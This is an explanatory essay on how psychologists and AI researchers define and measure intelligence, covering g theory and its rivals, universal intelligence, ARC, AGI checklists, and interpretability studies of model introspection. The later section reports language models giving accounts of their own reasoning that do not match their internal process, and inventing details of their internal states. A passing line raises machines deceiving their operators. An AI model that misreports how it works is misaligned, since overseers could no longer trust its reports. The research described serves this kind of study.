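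Psychologists next tried to state what they agreed on. In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about intelligence, class and race, caused another public row. That December the *Wall Street Journal* published "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement drafted by Linda Gottfredson. She had invited 131 experts to sign it, and 52 did. They defined intelligence as a very general ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas and learn quickly and from experience, and said that intelligence tests measure it well.

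In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) complain that this definition is really a list of examples. We can't use a list to decide whether something that isn't on it, such as a sense of direction, should count. They prefer to define human intelligence as a person's maximum ability to achieve new goals using perception and thought.

The American Psychological Association's task force, chaired by Ulric Neisser, published its own report in 1996. The task force agreed that test scores predict important outcomes, and reported that they correlate at about .50 with school grades. But it described several competing ideas of intelligence without choosing one, and concluded that tests leave out some forms of intelligence, including creativity, wisdom and practical sense. The two groups largely agreed on what the scores predict but disagreed about how much of intelligence the tests measure.

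### Other explanations of the same correlations

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson criticised the basic idea of g theory by showing that tests could correlate in the way Spearman had found even if no general ability existed. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) nevertheless write that the idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

Suppose that the mind has 100 small elements, and that being good at one tells you nothing about whether someone is good at another. Each test uses 50 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the total of how good they are at those 50. On average, half of the elements in one test will also be in any other test, so two tests will share about 25. Since all the elements vary equally, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test:

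r = 25 / 50 = .5

A factor analysis of many such tests would show a strong general factor, with loadings of about .71 (since .71 × .71 ≈ .5), even though no element is in every test.

The model can also produce the pattern that most impressed Spearman. If one test uses a proportion p of the elements and another uses a proportion q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. This is a product of one number for each test, as in Spearman's theory. A test that uses 80% of the elements will have a loading of about .89, and one that uses 20% will have a loading of about .45. In this model, the first test has a higher loading because it uses more elements, whereas Spearman would say that it depends more on g.

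One could call the total of all 100 elements a person's general ability. This total would summarize the person's abilities without causing them, just as a low average price in a shop doesn't cause any of the goods to be cheap.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and reasoning helps her to work out what new words mean. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that the researchers adapted equations from biology that describe how populations of different species affect each other. In a simple case with two abilities, each grows until it reaches

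x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂
x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁

K is the level an ability would reach alone, and M is how much it gains from the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2M / (1 + M²). When M is .25, that is about .47. So two abilities that start out unrelated can end up as closely related as the tests in Thomson's example.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. They think each test question requires several mental processes, some specific to a subject and others, such as keeping attention on a goal, useful in many subjects. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, no single process is necessary for every question on every test. Unlike Thomson, they attribute the correlations mostly to a limited number of attention and control processes.

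These processes also act as bottlenecks. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a strength in one specific process can make up for a weakness in another in the same subject, but general processes can't compensate for each other in this way. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to remember the goal and ignore a distraction. If she does the first 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, independently, she will manage both 45% of the time. Even if she never forgot the goal, this would rise only to 50%.

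The correlations alone can't settle which theory is right. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes Riet van Bork and colleagues' point that any positive manifold will support a general factor model, "whether or not a general factor underlies the data". It also reports that network models, in which abilities are linked directly, have fitted intelligence data better than two kinds of model with g. But a link in such a model shows only that two scores go together, not that one ability improves the other.

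| Theory | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One general ability | One measurable property of the brain that affects every test in proportion to its loading |
| Thomson's sampling | Identified elements, with higher correlations between tests that share more of them |
| Mutualism | Later gains in other abilities after people train one of them |
| Process overlap | Attention and control processes that account for the correlations once researchers measure them |

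*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) provides some evidence for mutualism from a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fit the results better than a model with g, or one in which reasoning helps people learn words but not the reverse. But the researchers did not control what anyone learned, so something else, such as a good school, could have caused both kinds of improvement.

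Training experiments are a stronger test, and their results have been less encouraging. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined the results of 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. People got better at similar memory tasks, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at reasoning. Supporters of mutualism can reply that the effects may be weak and take years to build up. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that abilities needn't affect each other strongly, or in both directions. These replies may be right, but they also make the theory harder to disprove.

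Researchers have started testing process overlap theory too. In *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) tested it with data from 228 people and described the nature of the positive manifold as still unclear. More than one of the theories could be partly right, since different tests might use some of the same processes while people's abilities also help each other grow.

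### Prediction without agreement

A century after Spearman's paper, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) described research on cognitive abilities as one of the few parts of psychology with a coherent body of knowledge that had held up over time. Sternberg and Kaufman wrote that there was more agreement about the answers than about which questions those answers addressed. Both descriptions seem fair, since psychologists can use a test score to predict school grades better than chance without agreeing on what the score measures.

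This may be how science normally works. For decades, geneticists predicted how plants and animals would inherit traits while they disagreed about what a gene was and didn't know what genes were made of. They had found a reliable pattern and named its unknown cause. If intelligence is similar, the competing definitions are early guesses, and psychologists should expect to replace them once they know what causes the positive manifold.

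On a less favourable reading, psychologists disagree because the word "intelligence" covers several things with no common cause. Successful predictions don't rule this out, since a postcode helps to predict people's income, health and exam results without measuring any one thing about them. Geneticists had evidence that genes were on chromosomes long before they understood DNA, whereas psychologists still don't know whether g refers to any single thing.

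The first reading fits the research on test scores fairly well, because psychologists have refined Spearman's methods and can now compare his theory with specific rivals. The second fits the symposia better, because many of the experts were answering different questions, such as what intelligence is for, what it consists of and why some people have more of it.

Factor analysis is relevant only to the last of these. If everyone had the same abilities, tests would have no differences to measure and there would be no g, but people could still reason. So even if psychologists agreed on the cause of g, they would still have to explain how anyone solves a problem, and they would need a different kind of definition to decide whether an animal or a machine is intelligent.

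## Definitions of intelligence meant to cover machines

In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Gignac and Szodorai object that such definitions are circular, because they don't define human intelligence. These definitions are also too broad. People need intelligence to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but a pocket calculator doesn't seem intelligent when it does the same. Later definitions are more exact, but they differ on which machines are intelligent and why.

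### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a fly or a chatbot. They collected earlier definitions, summarised them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the summary into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing actions in the light of what has happened so far.
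- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
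- Σ means adding up the results for every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose an environment tosses two coins once and gives a reward of 1 if the agent correctly guesses the number of heads. An agent that guesses one head has an expected reward of 0.5, and an agent that guesses two has an expected reward of 0.25. If the shortest program for this game is 10 bits long, the game's weight is 1/1,024, so it adds about 0.0005 to the first agent's intelligence and 0.0002 to the second's.

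The weights are those Solomonoff gave to hypotheses. Legg and Hutter defend them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests reward people for using this principle. Anyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

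*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The number sequence shows that test writers prefer simple rules, but not that a machine's performance should count for more in simple environments than in complicated ones.

By this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter describe a much simpler program that records its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whatever worked best. It would score higher than Deep Blue because it could learn a little in many environments. They also suggest, less intuitively, that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised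 for information from human senses.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The formula doesn't specify a reference machine, and the choice of machine can determine which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. In an environment called Repeat, it earns a reward for pressing the same button as last time, and in one called Alternate, it earns a reward for switching. The second press can earn 1/2, the third 1/4, the fourth 1/8 and so on, so an agent can earn at most 1 in total.

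One agent, Stubborn, always presses the left button. Another, Learner, starts by switching and changes to repeating if switching earns nothing. In Repeat, Learner misses the first reward of 1/2 but earns all the others, which also add up to 1/2. In Alternate, it earns every reward.

Suppose that on one reference machine, the shortest program for Repeat is 2 bits long and the shortest program for Alternate is 5. This might happen if the machine had a built-in command for checking whether two things are the same. On a second machine, the lengths are reversed. A 2-bit environment has a weight of 1/4, and a 5-bit environment 1/32.

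| | Stubborn | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in Repeat | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward in Alternate | 0 | 1 |
| Score on the first machine | 0.250 | 0.156 |
| Score on the second machine | 0.031 | 0.266 |

On the first machine, the agent that never learns anything is the more intelligent one.

These scores leave out every other environment, where Learner might catch up, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that including all the environments doesn't remove the problem. They considered AIXI, an imaginary agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Whatever AIXI does first, there is an environment where that action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that takes a different first action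 scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives it almost the highest possible score.

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking. They noted that each machine can simulate any other using a translation program, which limits how much the complexities can differ. But a translation program of only 20 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. They hoped that the choice among simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's examples don't refute this, because they rely on strange machines designed to cause trouble. But nobody has found a neutral way to say which machines are simple, because measuring a machine's simplicity itself requires a reference machine.

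Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a usable version, but acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

The definition also ignores how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up all its answers in a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter showed that a table of what AIXI would do in its first steps can score as close to AIXI as one likes, if it covers enough steps. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They want machines that can solve a huge range of problems, and don't care whether they do so with a clever method or an absurdly large table.

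### Learning efficiently

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, disagrees. He argues that skill alone isn't evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or providing unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. Each task contributes roughly

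value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Value is how much we care about the task.
- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the shortest solution that someone would still have to supply, given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
- Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system has from the start.
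- Experience is the amount of new and relevant information the system receives while learning, on the same scale.

The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, and over the different courses of training that the system might receive.

Two systems might reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, both starting with a tenth of the solution. If one needs 0.4 units of experience, its efficiency is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1.2. If the other needs 1.4 units, its efficiency is 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.4), or 0.4. By this measure, the first system is three times as intelligent on this task.

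Block's table is intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but not by Chollet's. If the table already contains the solution to every task, there is nothing left to work out, so the generalisation difficulty is 0 and so is the table's intelligence. Likewise, a chess champion shows no intelligence, in Chollet's sense, by playing an opening she memorised years ago, though she needed intelligence to become a champion.

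Chollet's formula also uses shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and it depends to some extent on a reference machine. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he doesn't claim it applies to every possible environment. He thinks intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, and that researchers should choose tasks that matter to humans. This avoids the contrived environments that Leike and Hutter used, but it also builds human interests into the measure.

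Some critics think Chollet has defined only part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one way to show intelligence, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Gignac and Szodorai similarly argue that learning is only one of many mental abilities. Chollet can reply that he wasn't trying to capture the everyday idea. He wrote that many definitions may be valid and that his was meant to guide research.

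### The ARC tests

Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For instance, a red shape might move until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every square correct.

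ARC doesn't require language or school knowledge. Chollet wanted it to depend only on what he thought people were born with, namely a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private, so that developers couldn't program in the answers. Three people with high IQs solved every puzzle between them. He wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning method seemed able to make progress on ARC.

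That is no longer true of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, or of its successor, ARC-AGI-2. In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles within two attempts, but the best AI systems then scored under 5%. In February 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

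The Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 the following month. It consists of small games with no instructions, and players have to work out the rules and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, who can solve all the games. At launch, leading AI systems scored below 1%.

The high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 show that the systems can work out unfamiliar rules from little information, but not that they are intelligent by Chollet's definition, because nobody has measured their priors and experience. A language model has read more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes, and its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles. Chollet wrote that people shouldn't use such a test to compare systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to his definition than the earlier versions because it counts how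 much a system has to try out during a game, though it doesn't count what the system learned beforehand.

Skill at solving puzzles may also differ from general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one type of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that type. When Chollet launched ARC, he said the link between solving its puzzles and general intelligence was unproven. He predicted that a machine able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative.

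### When standards move

People who work on AI have long complained that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time someone got a computer to do something such as play good draughts, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". Similarly, Legg and Hutter point out that people once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence.

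Chollet thinks the critics were largely right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Playing chess well is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person, but it was poor evidence of intelligence in Deep Blue, because its engineers had done the learning. Someone who had proposed chess as a test of machine intelligence was wrong about what it showed, and could reasonably change their mind.

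Replacing a test is also different from replacing a definition. The Foundation has introduced two new versions of ARC, but Chollet's definition is still the one he published in 2019. In the same paper he suggested a better test, much like ARC-AGI-3, that would be interactive and score systems by how much feedback they needed.

The complaint still has some force. If critics find a new fault with every test a machine passes, no result could persuade them. They can guard against this by saying in advance what result would change their minds, and by asking whether each fault would also disqualify people. The objection that a machine only learned a skill from examples, for instance, also applies to most human skills.

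### Human abilities as a checklist

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities. They chose which abilities to include using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a modern version of the hierarchy of abilities that psychologists built from a century of test scores. They divided the abilities into ten groups, each worth 10% of the total score, and chose tasks for each group, such as explaining the Congress of Vienna or recalling the gist of a film.

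| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. It shows that GPT-5 had reached the standard in mathematics but scored zero for storing new memories, a deficit that would severely disable a person.

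The total depends heavily on how one groups the abilities. If we treated general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as a single ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47%. Averaging also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it could never learn a new job. If we multiplied the ten scores together instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

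A more basic objection is that psychologists found these ten groups by studying how people differ from each other. People who reason well about one kind of new problem tend to reason well about others, so a few tasks can stand in for many. We can't assume the same of a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by testing many narrow abilities within each group, but the groups themselves still come from studies of people.

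Apes and machines that outperform people are hard cases for the definition. A chimpanzee would score almost nothing for reading, mathematics or general knowledge, though it can learn, remember and solve new problems. A machine that proved theorems no human could prove would get no extra credit for it, since no ability can count for more than 10% of the score. Neither case shows that the method is wrong, because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure how close AI is to human level, not intelligence in general.

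### One definition for people and machines

Gignac and Szodorai tried to make the human and machine definitions match. They define both kinds of intelligence as a maximum ability to achieve new goals, using perception and thought in people and computational algorithms in machines. To measure it, they require a new task, the same procedure for every test-taker and objective scoring.

They criticise Legg and Hutter for not requiring that goals be new. Without that requirement, they argue, we can't distinguish intelligence from achievement, which comes from being taught, or from expertise, which comes from long practice. They concluded in April 2024 that AI systems had shown artificial achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of artificial intelligence. The ARC results since then weaken this conclusion, because the private puzzles were new to the systems that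 solved them.

It can be hard to judge how new a task is. An exam question may be new in its wording but closely resemble thousands of questions in a model's training data. A student who has worked through past papers may also have seen similar questions, but examiners have a fair idea of what students have seen, while outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

Measuring a system's maximum ability can also conflict with using the same procedure for everyone. Suppose a model does much better on a test when its developer adds software tailored to the model. The higher score is closer to the model's maximum ability, but other systems did not take the test with that software. This conflict is seldom large when psychologists test people, because a willing person who understands the instructions usually does about as well as they can.

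Gignac and Szodorai also suggest that AGI could be a factor extracted from the scores of many AI systems on many tasks, the machine counterpart of g. Researchers could calculate such a factor, but newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the scores might correlate simply because some developers had more data and computing power.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can rank all intelligent beings. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and they see no way of weighting them that isn't arbitrary. A system that scores 3.56 under one model of intelligence will score very differently under another that is just as plausible.

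They also think it is anthropocentric to measure every mind against the human pattern of abilities. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A dolphin that judged people by how well they perform in its environment would make the same mistake as a person who judged a chess computer by its ability to find the city hall.

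Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence. It will be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and may combine brilliant insights with mistakes that hardly any person would make. This affects how much we can learn from one result:

- A single failure, even at something obvious, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. If an adult can't count the letters in a short word, we can infer a lot about what else she can't do. We can't infer the same things about a language model.
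- A single success doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. A high IQ score says something about a person's other abilities because these go together in people, and they may not go together in a machine.

The first point applies only to failures taken one at a time, so it doesn't justify dismissing every failure as merely strange. A system that fails at many different kinds of tasks lacks general intelligence by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. Even a single failure can matter a great deal to someone who needs that task done.

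We can still compare some systems without a single scale. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. But this works only with a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that if we count every environment a computer could simulate, no agent can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. There is always an environment that rewards the second agent for exactly what it does and punishes the first for doing anything else.

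Before we can say that one system is more intelligent than another, we have to choose which tasks count. Chollet thinks it is legitimate, and even necessary, to choose tasks that matter to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that people can do this, but think the result reflects our interests as much as it reflects the machine. These views are compatible as long as nobody mistakes a score on such tasks for a measure of intelligence in general.

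### Whether anyone needs a definition

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can manage without a precise definition of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they recommend using "intelligence" as a label for something we have observed but don't yet understand well. In the last thirty years, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains must help to explain this, whatever philosophers call it, just as a forest fire burns you whether or not you understand its chemistry.

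Definitions of intelligence meant to cover machines judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. If a machine did excellent scientific research thousands of times faster than people, someone might object that it wasn't truly intelligent because it reached its conclusions in an unusual way. The objection might be correct under some definitions, but the research would have the same effect on the world.

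This is a good reply to anyone who says that machines can't be dangerous until we have defined intelligence. It is less helpful for deciding whether "intelligence" refers to one thing. Fires all involve much the same chemical reaction, but humans differ from chimpanzees in language, teaching and knowledge accumulated over many generations, as well as in their individual brains. A machine might have only some of these advantages. Boring similarly took test scores as a starting point, and a century later psychologists still don't know whether g is one thing.

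Yudkowsky and Soares's warning doesn't depend on whether intelligence is a single ability. A machine that could design weapons and deceive its operators would be dangerous even if those two abilities were unrelated. In such cases, one can name the abilities instead of using the word "intelligence".

People do need a definition when something depends on whether a machine counts as intelligent. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, because some of the terms of their partnership depended on it. The panel could not simply point to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would require it to check whether the system could store new memories. Chollet's would require it to find out how much training the system had needed, which would make no difference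 under Legg and Hutter's.

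## Whether language models can report how they think

Language models' accounts of their own thinking are easier to check than people's. When a model solves a problem and answers questions about how it did so, researchers can partly observe and change the process those answers describe. They can do this without deciding whether the model is conscious.

A model could seem to understand itself in three ways. It could state a correct method for solving a problem, detect something about its own internal state, or predict whether it will succeed at a task. These abilities can occur separately. A student can recite the method for long division even if she copied her answer from a neighbour. She can notice that she is tired without knowing how she does long division, and she can expect to fail a test just because her friends did.

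### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. They traced what happened inside the model with the same method that had revealed the unspoken step "Texas" in its answer about Dallas. The method looks for features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can match to a meaning. They found two sets of steps running in parallel:

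- One estimates the total. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got there, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. When they traced the sum within this conversation, they found the same features as before.

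Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened whatever connections led to correct totals. It also taught the model to imitate the explanations of addition in its training text, but nothing made those explanations match the model's own method. So the model could describe a correct method that it had not used.

This example is a single sum, and the question was ambiguous, because someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want a reason to believe the answer, which the school method provides. The tracing method also works on a simplified copy of the model, so it could have missed other steps. But the researchers have good evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's answers. The feature was also active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The model could find the year by adding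 1959 to the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

### Inserting a concept

To test whether a model can detect its own internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by creating the states artificially. The procedure had three steps:

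1. Record the model's activity when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can insert "thoughts" into its activity and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an inserted thought. On some trials, add the pattern to its activity while it processes the question and answers.

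To succeed, the model had to report an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason might have read its own output and inferred that something was wrong, as an outside observer could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey inserted the patterns at the best strength and place in the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an inserted concept, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The inserted patterns did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it towards "yes".

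In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted the pattern for "ocean" and the model denied having any inserted thought, but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording even though the model didn't report it. Successful replies often included details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt intense, and Lindsey thought the model might have made these up.

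Another experiment resembles the one in which people defended a choice of photograph they had not made. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own, even though it had not chosen it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text.

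### What detection requires

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models in these experiments may have detected only that something was unusual. In Lindsey's main test, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with an inserted concept, so detecting something unusual would produce the same answers as introspection.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They could not test the same version of Claude, so they used models that anyone can download. Two of these, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, had few false alarms and detected a fair number of inserted concepts, as Claude had. But they also often reported an inserted thought when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When the researchers offered a separate answer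 for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

This is a good reason to doubt that the models were specifically detecting interference with their activity, but it doesn't show that they can't introspect. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing their causes. A person, for example, may know she is anxious without knowing why. Lindsey also found that Claude models could often name a concept inserted into their activity while they read a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly, which suggests they did not simply mistake the concept for part of the text.

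*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how open models detect inserted patterns. In Gemma 3 27B, one group of features promotes the answer "no" by default. Many other features respond to these patterns and suppress that group, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, so a model can detect that something is there without being able to identify it.

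The same work shows how much these reports depend on training. Before developers trained Gemma to behave as an assistant, it reported an inserted thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The trained version gave no false alarms, but at one insertion strength it detected only 10.8% of the inserted concepts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity behind its refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. So a model may deny having an internal state because of how developers trained it to answer, even when information about that state is available inside it.

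That information may also be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences to read, altered its activity during one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a simple statistical program to answer the same question from a single measurement of the model's activity. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

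| Stage of the model's training | Program's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The program scored 37% even on an untrained network with random connections. The model therefore had to learn to use the information, but didn't need to examine much of its own processing to get it. The alteration was also four times the size of the model's normal activity. A person's ability to say which finger someone has pinched is even weaker evidence that she knows how she adds.

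### What a model can put into words

Inserted concepts are artificial, so it would be more useful to know which of its ordinary states a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. Anthropic's plain-language introduction to the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these patterns to an image that comes to mind. A person can describe such an image, but not how her brain controls her posture.

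In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of these reportable patterns and a remainder. The reportable part typically accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variance, but swapping it alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

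The researchers chose these patterns for their effect on words, so some relationship between the patterns and what the model says is guaranteed. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it activated the pattern for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

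The model can also use information without putting it into this reportable form. In another experiment, the researchers showed it text with lines of about equal length. When it continued the text, it started new lines in about the right places, but none of the reportable patterns were for numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number patterns appeared and the model answered 46. When they replaced any pattern for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties, the answer became 65, but the same replacement did not change where the model broke lines.

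This is like tacit knowledge in one respect, since the model uses a quantity in a skill without representing it in words. But it could report the quantity when asked, whereas the people catching balls described their gaze wrongly even while attending to it. The line-length experiment also concerns the information the model has, not how the model computed it. A model might report the number 46 correctly and still give a false account of how it counted.

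### Predicting its own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson required people's reports to be more accurate than an observer's guesses before counting them as evidence of inside information, which AI researchers call privileged access. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, applied a similar standard to language models. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character, and trained another model to make the same predictions from the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on harder ones, such as predicting features of a long story.

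A model could have this advantage without knowing how it works or why it behaves as it does. To predict the second character of its answer, it could simulate itself by starting to produce the answer internally and reading off the character. Singh and colleagues make a similar point.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They measured each model's knowledge directly by checking which of two sentences it gave a higher probability, then asked it which sentence was better. If models introspect, their answers should match their own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The comparison needed a nearly identical model because two very different models may disagree for reasons unrelated to introspection.

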